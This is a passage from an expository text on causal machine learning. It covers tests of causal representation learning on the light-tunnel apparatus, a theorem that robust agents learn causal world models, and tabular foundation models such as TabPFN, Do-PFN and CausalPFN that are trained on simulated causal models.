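Researchers who propose such methods usually test them on data simulated to fit the methods' assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) instead uses a real apparatus, one of two introduced in *The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024).

The light tunnel is a long box with a light source at one end and a camera at the other. Between them are two polarisers, filters that pass light vibrating in one direction, mounted on rotating frames. A computer controls five inputs, which are the true factors: the brightness of the red, green and blue LEDs, each from 0 to 255, and the angles θ₁ and θ₂ of the polarisers. The tunnel also has light sensors at three positions, a meter for the current the light source draws, and a sensor for each angle.

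The physics is simple. Pixel values rise roughly in proportion to the LED settings until the camera overexposes, and the polarisers dim the light by a factor proportional to

cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀

where β₀ is a small constant, because crossed polarisers still let a little light through. This factor depends only on the difference between the angles. Settings of 10° and 40° dim the light exactly as much as 40° and 70°, and a method can distinguish them only by a faint halo of reflections from the frames.

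The halo provides enough information, because a small network that saw the true settings during training predicted all five factors from new images with an R² (the share of the variation that a prediction explains) of 0.976. A method that never sees the true settings has a much harder task.

Noise is an important difference between the tunnel and the setting of the theorem above. The LEDs flicker at 2,000 cycles per second and the sensors add noise, so the same settings never give quite the same image. The polariser angles also change the relative strength of these disturbances, so the noise can't be treated as a fixed amount added at the end.

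The researchers deliberately had software choose the five inputs according to an SCM they wrote, so the arrows between the factors are artificial and only the mixing is real. Gamella and colleagues also built a noiseless simulator of the tunnel and ran every method on its output to check whether noise caused any failures.

### Three methods, three failures

CCRL, a contrastive learning method by Buchholz and colleagues, trains a network to distinguish images without interventions from images with an intervention on one factor. This amounts to estimating density ratios like the one in the proof. The method assumes linear mechanisms with Gaussian noise, an assumption the software SCM satisfied. The data were 10,000 images without interventions and, for each of the five factors, 10,000 images with an intervention on that factor.

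The multiview method by Yao and colleagues trains one encoder per sensor group so that the encodings agree on what the groups share. The camera depends on all five factors. The lamp's current and the first two pairs of light sensors depend only on the colours, and each angle sensor depends on one angle. Making the encodings of the camera and an angle sensor agree should therefore isolate that angle.

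To test CITRIS, Gamella and colleagues recorded 100,000 steps in the light tunnel. The red brightness and the first polariser's angle, θ₁, drifted at random. The green brightness moved towards the red, and the blue towards the green. The second polariser turned towards the first when blue was brighter than red, and away from it otherwise. At 70% of the steps, the computer set one factor to a random value. CITRIS received the list of these interventions.

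The table gives the results for CCRL and CITRIS. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average absolute correlation between the true and learned factors, paired to maximise that average. It is 1 for perfect recovery.

| Method and score | Best possible | Real tunnel | Simulated tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCRL, MCC | 1 | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| CCRL, errors in the causal graph | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
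| CITRIS, R² from the factor's own group | 1 | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS, highest R² from a wrong group | 0 | 0.620 | 0.636 |

Factors that are completely mixed can still have a fairly high MCC. The diagonal coordinates of the ball, for example, have an MCC of 0.71, because each has a correlation of 0.71 with one true factor. CCRL's 0.285 on the real tunnel is therefore very poor, and its 0.891 in the simulator is what a rotation of about 27 degrees would give in the two-factor example. CCRL's graph in the simulator was nearly right. The researchers kept as many arrows as the true graph has, so each misplaced or reversed arrow counts as two errors, and an error count of 2.0 means one wrong arrow. On the real images, almost four arrows were wrong on average, and the graph changed with each of the five random starts. None of the 54 combinations of training settings raised the recovery score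 above 0.36.

In one run from the search over training settings, the multi-view method reached R² scores of 0.81 for red, 0.71 for green and 0.88 for blue when it compared the camera with the light sensors. This was the only success on data from the real tunnel, even though different colours can give similar sensor readings, which violates the theory's assumptions. Scores were only about 0.38 when the method compared the camera with the angle sensors, although this task seemed easier because an angle sensor's reading is almost a copy of the angle. The encodings of colour alone predicted the second polariser's angle, θ₂, better, with an R² of 0.64, because the software SCM makes θ₂ depend on the colours.

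The angle encoders worked, but the image encoder did not find the angles. It was capable of finding them, since Gamella and colleagues got an R² of 0.993 when they trained the same encoder with the true angles as labels. They guessed after the fact that the colours are easier to learn because the image already has separate red, green and blue channels, while the angles leave only subtle traces.

CITRIS failed on both kinds of data, although its theory allows for noisy observations. Training for twice as long, fixing the assignment of hidden numbers to factors, and matching the number of hidden numbers to the number of factors made no difference. However, Gamella and colleagues left out an extra score that Lippe and colleagues had used to choose among trained models, because computing it requires the true factors.

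### The diagnosis and the replies

The cause of failure is fairly clear only for CCRL, which worked in the simulator but not in the tunnel. The main difference between the two is noise. Gamella and colleagues think that detecting an intervention is a delicate statistical task, and that a noisy mixing process may make it too hard with the data available.

The other two did about equally badly on both, so noise can't be the main problem. The theory might not fit the tunnel, or training might fail to find the solution the theory predicts, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers reproduced earlier simulated results to check for bugs, and the developers of CCRL and the multi-view method helped them run the code. But the researchers can't rule out that a different architecture or more data would have helped. The simulated data may also be harder in one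 respect, because the simulator smooths away some of the reflections that distinguish the individual angles.

Gamella and colleagues corrected the paper after discussions with Francesco Locatello and colleagues. The original abstract in the conference proceedings says that all the methods fail to recover the factors on a system "where these methods are expected to work". The corrected version softens this conclusion, saying that the system satisfies the basic problem setup and that the methods fail to "consistently" recover the factors. The corrections also clarify that different settings always produce different images and fix a mistaken statement about R², but they don't change the scores.

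A method that fails on this tunnel will probably fail on more complicated systems, but Gamella and colleagues warn that success on the tunnel would prove little about how a method would do on those systems. The task is much easier if the method receives the tunnel's settings and sensor readings as variables and only has to find the arrows between them. Given these variables, GIES, an older search method, recovered 72% of the arrows in *CausalArena* (2026), though more than half the arrows it drew were wrong.

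Some later theoretical work, such as *Causal Representation Meets Stochastic Modeling under Generic Geometry* (2026), still assumes a noiseless, invertible mixing function. Other work uses several recordings of the same event with independent noise, according to the review of the field in *CausalGame* (2026). In the tunnel, this would mean taking several photographs at the same settings, since anything they have in common can't be flicker.

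Most new tests remain simulated, because real images rarely come with known factors. *CausalVerse* (2025) offers realistic renderings with known causes. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) reports results for four existing methods on its videos of falling objects:

| Method | MCC (higher is better) | Graph error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SuaVE | 0.438 | 0.577 |
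| IDOL | 0.307 | 0.533 |
| TDRL | 0.293 | 0.488 |
| CaRiNG | 0.129 | 0.400 |

The ranking by recovered factors is the reverse of the ranking by recovered arrows. This may be chance, since the differences in graph error are no larger than the variation between runs. Still, a good score on one task doesn't guarantee a good score on the other. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) finds that every common measure of recovery, including MCC and R², fails in at least one ordinary setting. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) instead uses statistical tests to check whether each learned variable depends on the factors it should measure and on no others.

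Some recent results are better. The method in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) recovered the exact causal graph of four yes-or-no factors from 10,000 rendered images of a seesaw, each reduced to 256 black or white pixels. *Unsupervised learning of physical concepts via causal representation learning* (Gilligan-Lee, 2026) proves that the causal variables of a physical system, and their number, can be recovered under conditions that ordinary experimental designs meet. Its method extracted spring constants and damping coefficients from recorded motion. It also made correct predictions for systems of a size not included in its training data, which is the kind of generalisation that researchers in causal representation learning hoped for. Neither result shows how well the methods would handle the tunnel's flicker and reflections.

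### Do capable agents learn causal models anyway?

Perhaps nobody needs to build causal structure into a network, because any system that copes with enough different situations will have learned it. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of this claim in *Robust agents learn causal world models*.

Their agent makes one decision to maximise a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. The environment is a causal graph whose variables have finitely many values and include all common causes. An intervention may set a variable or transform its values, for example by switching yes and no. A mixture applies one of several interventions at random. The theorem is that for almost all such tasks, the agent's best decisions under all mixtures of interventions determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. It also assumes that the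 decision does not affect the parts of the environment that matter for the utility, and that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves.

A bet on the sprinkler graph from the first section shows how the proof works. The agent bets on whether the ground is wet and gets 1 if right and 0 if wrong. It knows which intervention took place, but we observe only its bets.

1. Consider a mixture that, with probability q, switches the sprinkler on and prevents rain, and otherwise forces the ground to be dry. If the sprinkler wets the ground with probability p, the ground is wet with probability qp.
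2. The best bet changes from "dry" to "wet" when qp passes 0.5. If the agent switches at q = 0.625, then p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.
3. Now replace the intervention on the sprinkler with one that makes the climate dry, and still prevent rain. If the agent switches at q = 0.893, the ground is wet with probability 0.56.
4. Without rain or sprinkler, suppose the ground is never wet. The sprinkler must then be on in 0.56/0.8 = 70% of cases when the climate is dry.

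Repeating the third and fourth steps for a wet climate shows whether the climate affects the sprinkler. The agent's bets about the ground reveal how the sprinkler works, even though it never bet on the sprinkler. This is why observing a single decision can be enough to find the arrows between variables further upstream.

A second theorem covers imperfect agents. Regret is the utility an agent loses compared with the best decision. If the agent may lose up to 0.05, it can switch decisions anywhere between qp = 0.475 and 0.525, so our estimate of p could be anything from 0.76 to 0.84 instead of 0.8. For small regrets, the error grows in proportion to the regret, and the estimated graph can miss weak arrows. A third theorem proves the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to make decisions with small regret under these interventions. Richens and Everitt also recovered graphs from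 simulated agents in 1,000 random environments with two hidden variables, and the errors grew with the permitted regret.

They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them, so choosing well requires knowing how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. The theorem doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will produce this knowledge. If the training data don't determine the direction of an arrow, as with the three-variable hospital table, no training method can produce an agent that copes with all the interventions.

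The main objection is that the condition is very demanding. The agent must do well under every mixture of interventions on every relevant variable, including ones it can't observe. Richens and Everitt accept that an agent that does well under only some of them may know only part of the graph. The restriction on decisions also excludes most control tasks, such as driving, though they expect the result to extend to these tasks. *General agents contain world models* (2025) covers agents that act on their environment and pursue many goals. It finds that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals, and that an agent that looks only one step ahead need not know how its actions change the environment.

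The word "learned" is also a difficulty, because the proof shows that someone could reconstruct the causal model from the agent's decisions, not that any part of the network represents the variables. Some evidence suggests that networks do form such representations. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 experiment in which a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match. But features that look meaningful inside a network need not be unique or recoverable. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes this point about sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding such features.

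The theorem also assumes that we already know the nodes, since we have to intervene on the sprinkler and the climate to reconstruct the graph. In the light tunnel, if an agent predicted well under every setting of the LEDs and polarisers, anyone who could turn those controls could use the agent to recover the arrows. Someone who had only the images would still have to discover that there were five controls.

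## Training on simulated causal models: TabPFN and its successors

TabPFN (Tabular Prior-data Fitted Network) is a neural network that fills in a missing column of a table, such as whether each patient recovered, from the other columns. It receives no causal graph, so causal structure enters only through its training data. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained it on about 130 million tables generated from random structural causal models (SCMs). The "prior" in its name is the simulator that generated these tables, which determines the network's assumptions about new ones.

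### How the training works

Each training table comes from a new SCM:

1. Sample a random causal graph without cycles.
2. Sample the equations. An arrow may carry a small neural network, a decision tree or a rule that sorts values into categories, all with random settings and added noise.
3. Feed random numbers into the nodes that have no parents and compute the other nodes in causal order. Each repetition gives one row.
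4. Pick some nodes at random as columns and one as the target, and discard the rest. Distort some columns, round others and delete some values, because real tables are messy.
5. Hide the target in some rows and train a transformer to predict it from everything else in the table.

Suppose the simulator draws four variables with these equations:

A := ε₁

B := 2A + ε₂

C := |B| − A + ε₃

D := (3 if C > 1, otherwise 0) + ε₄

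It then picks B and D as columns and C as the target, and discards A. With noise values of 1.0, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the first row has A = 1.0, B = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, C = 1.5 − 1.0 + 0.2 = 0.7 and D = 0.1. Three more draws complete the table:

| Row | A (discarded) | B | D | C (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.5 (hidden) |

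The network receives B and D for all four rows and C for the first three, and it outputs a probability distribution for C in row 4. The loss is −log q, where q is the probability the network gave to the narrow range containing the true value, 0.5. The loss is 1.61 if q is 20% and 0.92 if q is 40%. The actual training tables had up to 2,048 rows with visible targets and up to 160 columns.

A network that minimises this loss over many tables approximates a Bayesian forecast. That forecast averages the predictions of all the SCMs the simulator could have drawn, giving more weight to those that fit the visible rows. To use the trained network on a real table, one supplies the rows with known targets and the rows without, and the network predicts the missing targets in a single pass without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning, and language models pick up tasks from examples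 in their prompts in the same way.

The transformer does have a relational graph, but the layout of the table determines it, so the graph is the same whatever the causal relations between the variables. Each cell is a node that exchanges messages first with the other cells in its row and then with the other cells in its column, except that rows with hidden targets send nothing to other rows.

### Results on real tables

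Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. Their baselines included random forests, neural networks and gradient-boosted trees. Gradient-boosted trees add up the predictions of many small decision trees and had for years been the best method for tabular data. The table compares TabPFN with CatBoost, the strongest of the boosted-tree methods. Scores run from 0 for the worst method on a dataset to 1 for the best.

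| Task | TabPFN | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, default settings | 0.939 | 0.752 |
| Classification, tuned | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| Regression, default settings | 0.923 | 0.872 |
| Regression, tuned | 0.968 | 0.875 |

With default settings, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds on an average classification dataset and beat every baseline, even after the baselines had been tuned for four hours. It also beat AutoGluon, a system that tunes and combines many models, but on regression it had to be tuned first. The 2.8 seconds exclude TabPFN's one-time training, which took two weeks on eight graphics cards. TabPFN was also slow to predict new rows. For a table of 10,000 rows and 10 columns, one prediction took 0.2 seconds, compared with 0.0002 seconds for CatBoost.

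TabPFN's developers founded Prior Labs, which SAP has agreed to buy. The company's later versions of TabPFN handle much larger tables. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reached a million rows, and *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), released in September, combines a million rows with up to 6,000 columns. TabPFN-3.5 ranks first on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. It leads Google's TabFM by 84 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 62% of comparisons with TabFM. TabFM and other strong rivals, such as TabICLv2 and EXAONE-Tabular, are also pretrained networks that learn in context.

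The lead is smaller on harder data. BeyondArena includes tables whose test rows come from a later period or from a group, such as a hospital, that is absent from the training rows. TabPFN-3.5 ranks first overall, but tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks are better on the grouped, temporal and very large datasets. In medicine, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports that older methods performed as well as the foundation models.

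### Does it matter that the simulator is causal?

*TabStruct* (2025) argues from TabPFN's success that causal relationships between columns effectively model the structure of a large share of real tables. This is plausible because in a hospital table, for example, some columns cause the target, some result from it, some share an unrecorded cause with it, and some are unrelated to it. A random SCM produces all of these relationships. In the miniature example, D is an effect of the target, and the discarded variable A confounds B and C.

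However, TabPFN's training never uses what makes an SCM causal, which is its behaviour under intervention. The two hospital graphs from the second section, in which severity influences treatment or treatment influences severity, generate the same records. Replacing every SCM in the simulator with a different one that has the same observational distribution would not change the distribution of the training tables. The direction of the arrows therefore can't explain TabPFN's accuracy. If the SCMs help, they do so by producing realistic kinds of dependence, such as columns that each depend directly on only a few others.

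One could test whether the causal graphs matter by training one network on SCM tables and another on equally varied tables from a generator with no causal graph. No such experiment appears to have been published, and the closest evidence favours variety. The first TabPFN, from 2023, mixed SCMs with random neural networks, according to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026). Mitra, a rival model, mixes SCMs with ensembles of decision trees, and *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) says this mixture helps it model the boundaries between classes well. For TabPFN-3, Prior Labs added new ways to sample graphs and combine parent variables, along with spatial patterns, changes over time and test rows unlike the training rows. TabPFN-3.5 added more realistic groups and columns with many categories. Both versions also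 changed the network, so their gains don't show how much the simulator contributed.

*Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) examines whether the trained network has nevertheless learned causal information usable for causal discovery. It may have, since some arrows can be detected from data. But predictive training doesn't reward distinguishing between two graphs that fit a table equally well. Other groups train networks for causal discovery directly on simulated graphs.

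### Forecasts and interventions

The University of Freiburg article *From a Nature paper to a billion-dollar investment by SAP* states that TabPFN "learns causal relationships from synthetic data". This is easy to misread, because causal relationships generate the data, but the network learns to predict a hidden value in a system where no one has intervened.

In the miniature example, D is about 3 when C is above 1 and about 0 otherwise, so a good model uses D to predict C. In row 4, D is −0.1, so the prediction for C should be below 1. If somebody set D to 3 in that row, C would stay at 0.5, because D has no influence on it. TabPFN would still predict a value above 1 for a row with D = 3, which is correct if D happened to be 3 but wrong if somebody set it to 3.

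TabPFN can still help estimate an effect. Given the hospital records with a severity column, it can forecast each patient's recovery twice, once with treatment set to "yes" and once with "no". The average difference between the two forecasts is 0.20. Statisticians call this method an S-learner, and here it amounts to backdoor adjustment, which is correct for only one of the two hospital graphs. The researcher has to supply the graph because TabPFN only makes the forecasts. Prior Labs tested TabPFN-3 in several methods of this kind. It did better than TabPFN-2.5 on a benchmark of real experiments and slightly worse on RealCause, which simulates outcomes from models fitted to real data.

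### Do-PFN: training on simulated interventions

A simulator can also provide what no set of real records contains, namely the outcome of an intervention on the same system. Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, use this to change the training target. For each random SCM, they generate a table of undisturbed records. They then draw new cases, note their characteristics before treatment, set a yes-or-no treatment at random and compute the outcome with the arrows into treatment removed. The network receives the undisturbed table, a new case's characteristics and its treatment, and the loss is

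−log q(outcome | do(treatment), characteristics, undisturbed table)

The simulated graphs vary from table to table, and some contain hidden confounders. The network never receives the graph that produced a table, in training or in use.

Robertson and colleagues tested Do-PFN on six causal structures, with 100 simulated datasets for each. They also trained a matching model, Dont-PFN, on the same simulated systems to predict ordinary outcomes instead of the results of interventions. Do-PFN predicted the results of interventions significantly better than Dont-PFN, TabPFN and a random forest. Because Do-PFN and Dont-PFN were trained on the same systems, the difference between them must come from what each was trained to predict. In an extra test where treatment was independent of the other columns, ordinary regression models did about as well as Do-PFN. This is expected, because observing a treatment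 and setting it by intervention give the same answer in that case.

Do-PFN performed nearly as well as methods that were given the true graph and used TabPFN to fit its equations. Robertson and colleagues also tested it on two real datasets, on smartphone sales and law school admissions, that have widely accepted causal graphs. Do-PFN had lower errors than the other methods that lacked the graph. The "true" effects for these datasets came from a model fitted to the accepted graph, so the test measures agreement with that model.

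### CausalPFN: leaving out the hidden confounders

*CausalPFN* (Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues, 2025) makes the opposite choice about confounders. It trains only on simulated systems that satisfy ignorability, which means that the recorded characteristics include everything needed to adjust for confounding. For people with given characteristics, the network predicts one distribution for the average outcome with treatment and another for the average outcome without it. The difference between the two averages is the average effect of treatment for those people.

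They explain the choice with three systems that produce identical records but have average outcomes of 0, 2 and 10 under treatment. Suppose the truth is 2. If the simulator includes all three systems, the network's answer stays spread over 0, 2 and 10 however many records it receives. If the simulator includes only systems that can be distinguished by their records, the answer settles on 2 as the data grow. But if a user's data have a hidden confounder, the answer settles on the wrong number.

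Balazadeh and colleagues compared CausalPFN with about a dozen established estimators, some of them tuned, on 310 tasks with known effects. CausalPFN had the best average rank. The tasks came from three standard collections, IHDP, ACIC and Lalonde, which are designed for methods that adjust for recorded characteristics, so they test how well CausalPFN estimates effects when its assumption holds.

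Later models fall between the two or extend them. CausalFM trains on separate simulators for different ways of identifying an effect. MapPFN (2026) predicts the effects of gene perturbations from undisturbed data and the results of several experiments. The experimental results can rule out causal graphs that observational data alone can't.

### Answers inherited from the simulator

The main objection to these models is that, if the data don't determine an effect, the answer has to come from the simulator. For the hospital table, suppose a simulator draws the graph in which severity influences treatment half the time and the graph in which treatment influences severity the other half, and is equally likely to produce the table from either. The table then doesn't favor either graph, so the ideal network puts 50% on an effect of +0.20 and 50% on −0.10, for an average of +0.05. If the simulator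 draws the first graph 90% of the time, the average is +0.17. Data from a million more patients would change neither average. CausalPFN's simulator always treats severity as something to adjust for, so CausalPFN's estimate should be close to +0.20 even when the drug makes patients severe.

The reply is that a well-trained network should report the whole distribution, and users should look at that instead of the average. A user who sees 50% on +0.20 and 50% on −0.10 knows that the records don't determine which is right. Robertson and colleagues prove that their training gives the best approximation, averaged over the simulator's systems, to the true distribution of outcomes under intervention, but they add that this doesn't mean every effect can be estimated.

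Robertson and colleagues tested Do-PFN on a structure with a hidden confounder, where the effect is unidentifiable. Its predicted distributions were wide, and the true outcomes fell inside its prediction intervals about as often as they should. On the identifiable structures it was slightly underconfident. Do-PFN had a lower error than the other methods on the unidentifiable structure, and the researchers think it uses traces that the causal process leaves in the data. Some of those traces may be artifacts of the simulator, like the growing variances that revealed the causal order in the simulations used to test NOTEARS.

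This evidence has two gaps. First, the test datasets came from the same family of simulated systems as the training data, so the intervals were shown to be calibrated only for systems that match the simulator. They may not be calibrated for a real hospital, and Robertson and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. Second, Do-PFN predicts a distribution of outcomes, not of effects. In the evenly split example, it would forecast a treated patient's chance of recovery as 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 57.5%, the same forecast it would give if it were certain that the rate was 57.5%. When the outcome is yes or no, the user therefore can't distinguish chance from ignorance about the graph. CausalPFN's distribution over averages could show the difference, but its simulator excludes the cases where that difference would matter most.

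Without assumptions about confounding, the records can only bound the effect. Of the 1,000 patients, 250 received treatment and recovered, and 500 went without treatment. If everyone had received it, between 250 and 750 would have recovered. By the same reasoning, between 300 and 800 would have recovered if nobody had. The effect therefore lies between −0.55 and +0.45. More data would make these bounds more precise without bringing them closer together. If a network places most of its probability on a small part of that range, the concentration comes from its simulator. Stumpf and Quinzan's counterfactual network, described earlier, has the same property. They show that when a question is unidentifiable, the network returns an average over the SCMs compatible with the data.

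Even for identifiable effects, researchers have proved at best that these models' estimates approach the truth as data grow, according to *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* (2026). They have not established how the errors behave as the estimates converge, which one needs to know to trust a confidence interval.

### The same system with different columns recorded

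Each group tested its model on systems suited to it, which makes the results hard to compare. Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, instead simulate one system and vary only which columns the models receive. In every system, a confounder affects treatment and outcome, and the treatment works entirely through a mediator, an intermediate variable. The effect is the same in every version, but the way to identify it depends on the extra column:

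| Extra column | How it identifies the effect |
|---|---|
| The confounder | Backdoor adjustment |
| The mediator | Combine the treatment's effect on the mediator with the mediator's effect on the outcome |
| An instrument, which randomly nudges people towards treatment | Divide its effect on the outcome by its effect on treatment |
| Two noisy measurements of the confounder | Use them together in place of the confounder, under further conditions |

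For example, suppose a hospital sends reminder letters to randomly chosen patients. Of those sent a letter, 70% take the treatment and 56% recover, compared with 40% and 50% of the others. The effect of the treatment on recovery is then 0.06/0.30 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points. This calculation assumes that the letter affects recovery only through the treatment. It also assumes that the treatment has the same effect on the patients whom the letter persuades as on everyone else. Jung and colleagues build this second assumption into their simulations.

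No causal model was consistently the best, and the ranking changed a lot depending on which column was supplied. This is partly because no model was trained for all four versions. Jung and colleagues also altered the simulated systems, sometimes changing the effect and sometimes leaving it the same. The causal models sometimes changed their estimates when the effect had stayed the same, or failed to follow a real change, and each model failed in different ways.

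The alternative was to have TabPFN predict the ordinary quantities in the relevant formula, such as the four percentages in the letter example, and then use the formula to calculate the causal effect. This was competitive with the causal models and beat several of them. When the data determined only a range for the effect, estimators built on TabPFN also came closest to the true ends of that range. The researcher has to choose the formula, so the causal assumption behind it is visible, whereas in Do-PFN and CausalPFN the assumption is part of the training data.

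Jung and colleagues also tested the methods on real data where the true effect is known. They took three randomised trials and used as the outcome something measured before the trial began, such as the immune-cell counts of patients in an HIV drug trial. The treatment can't have affected these earlier measurements, so the correct estimate is zero for everyone. The method that came closest to zero varied from trial to trial.
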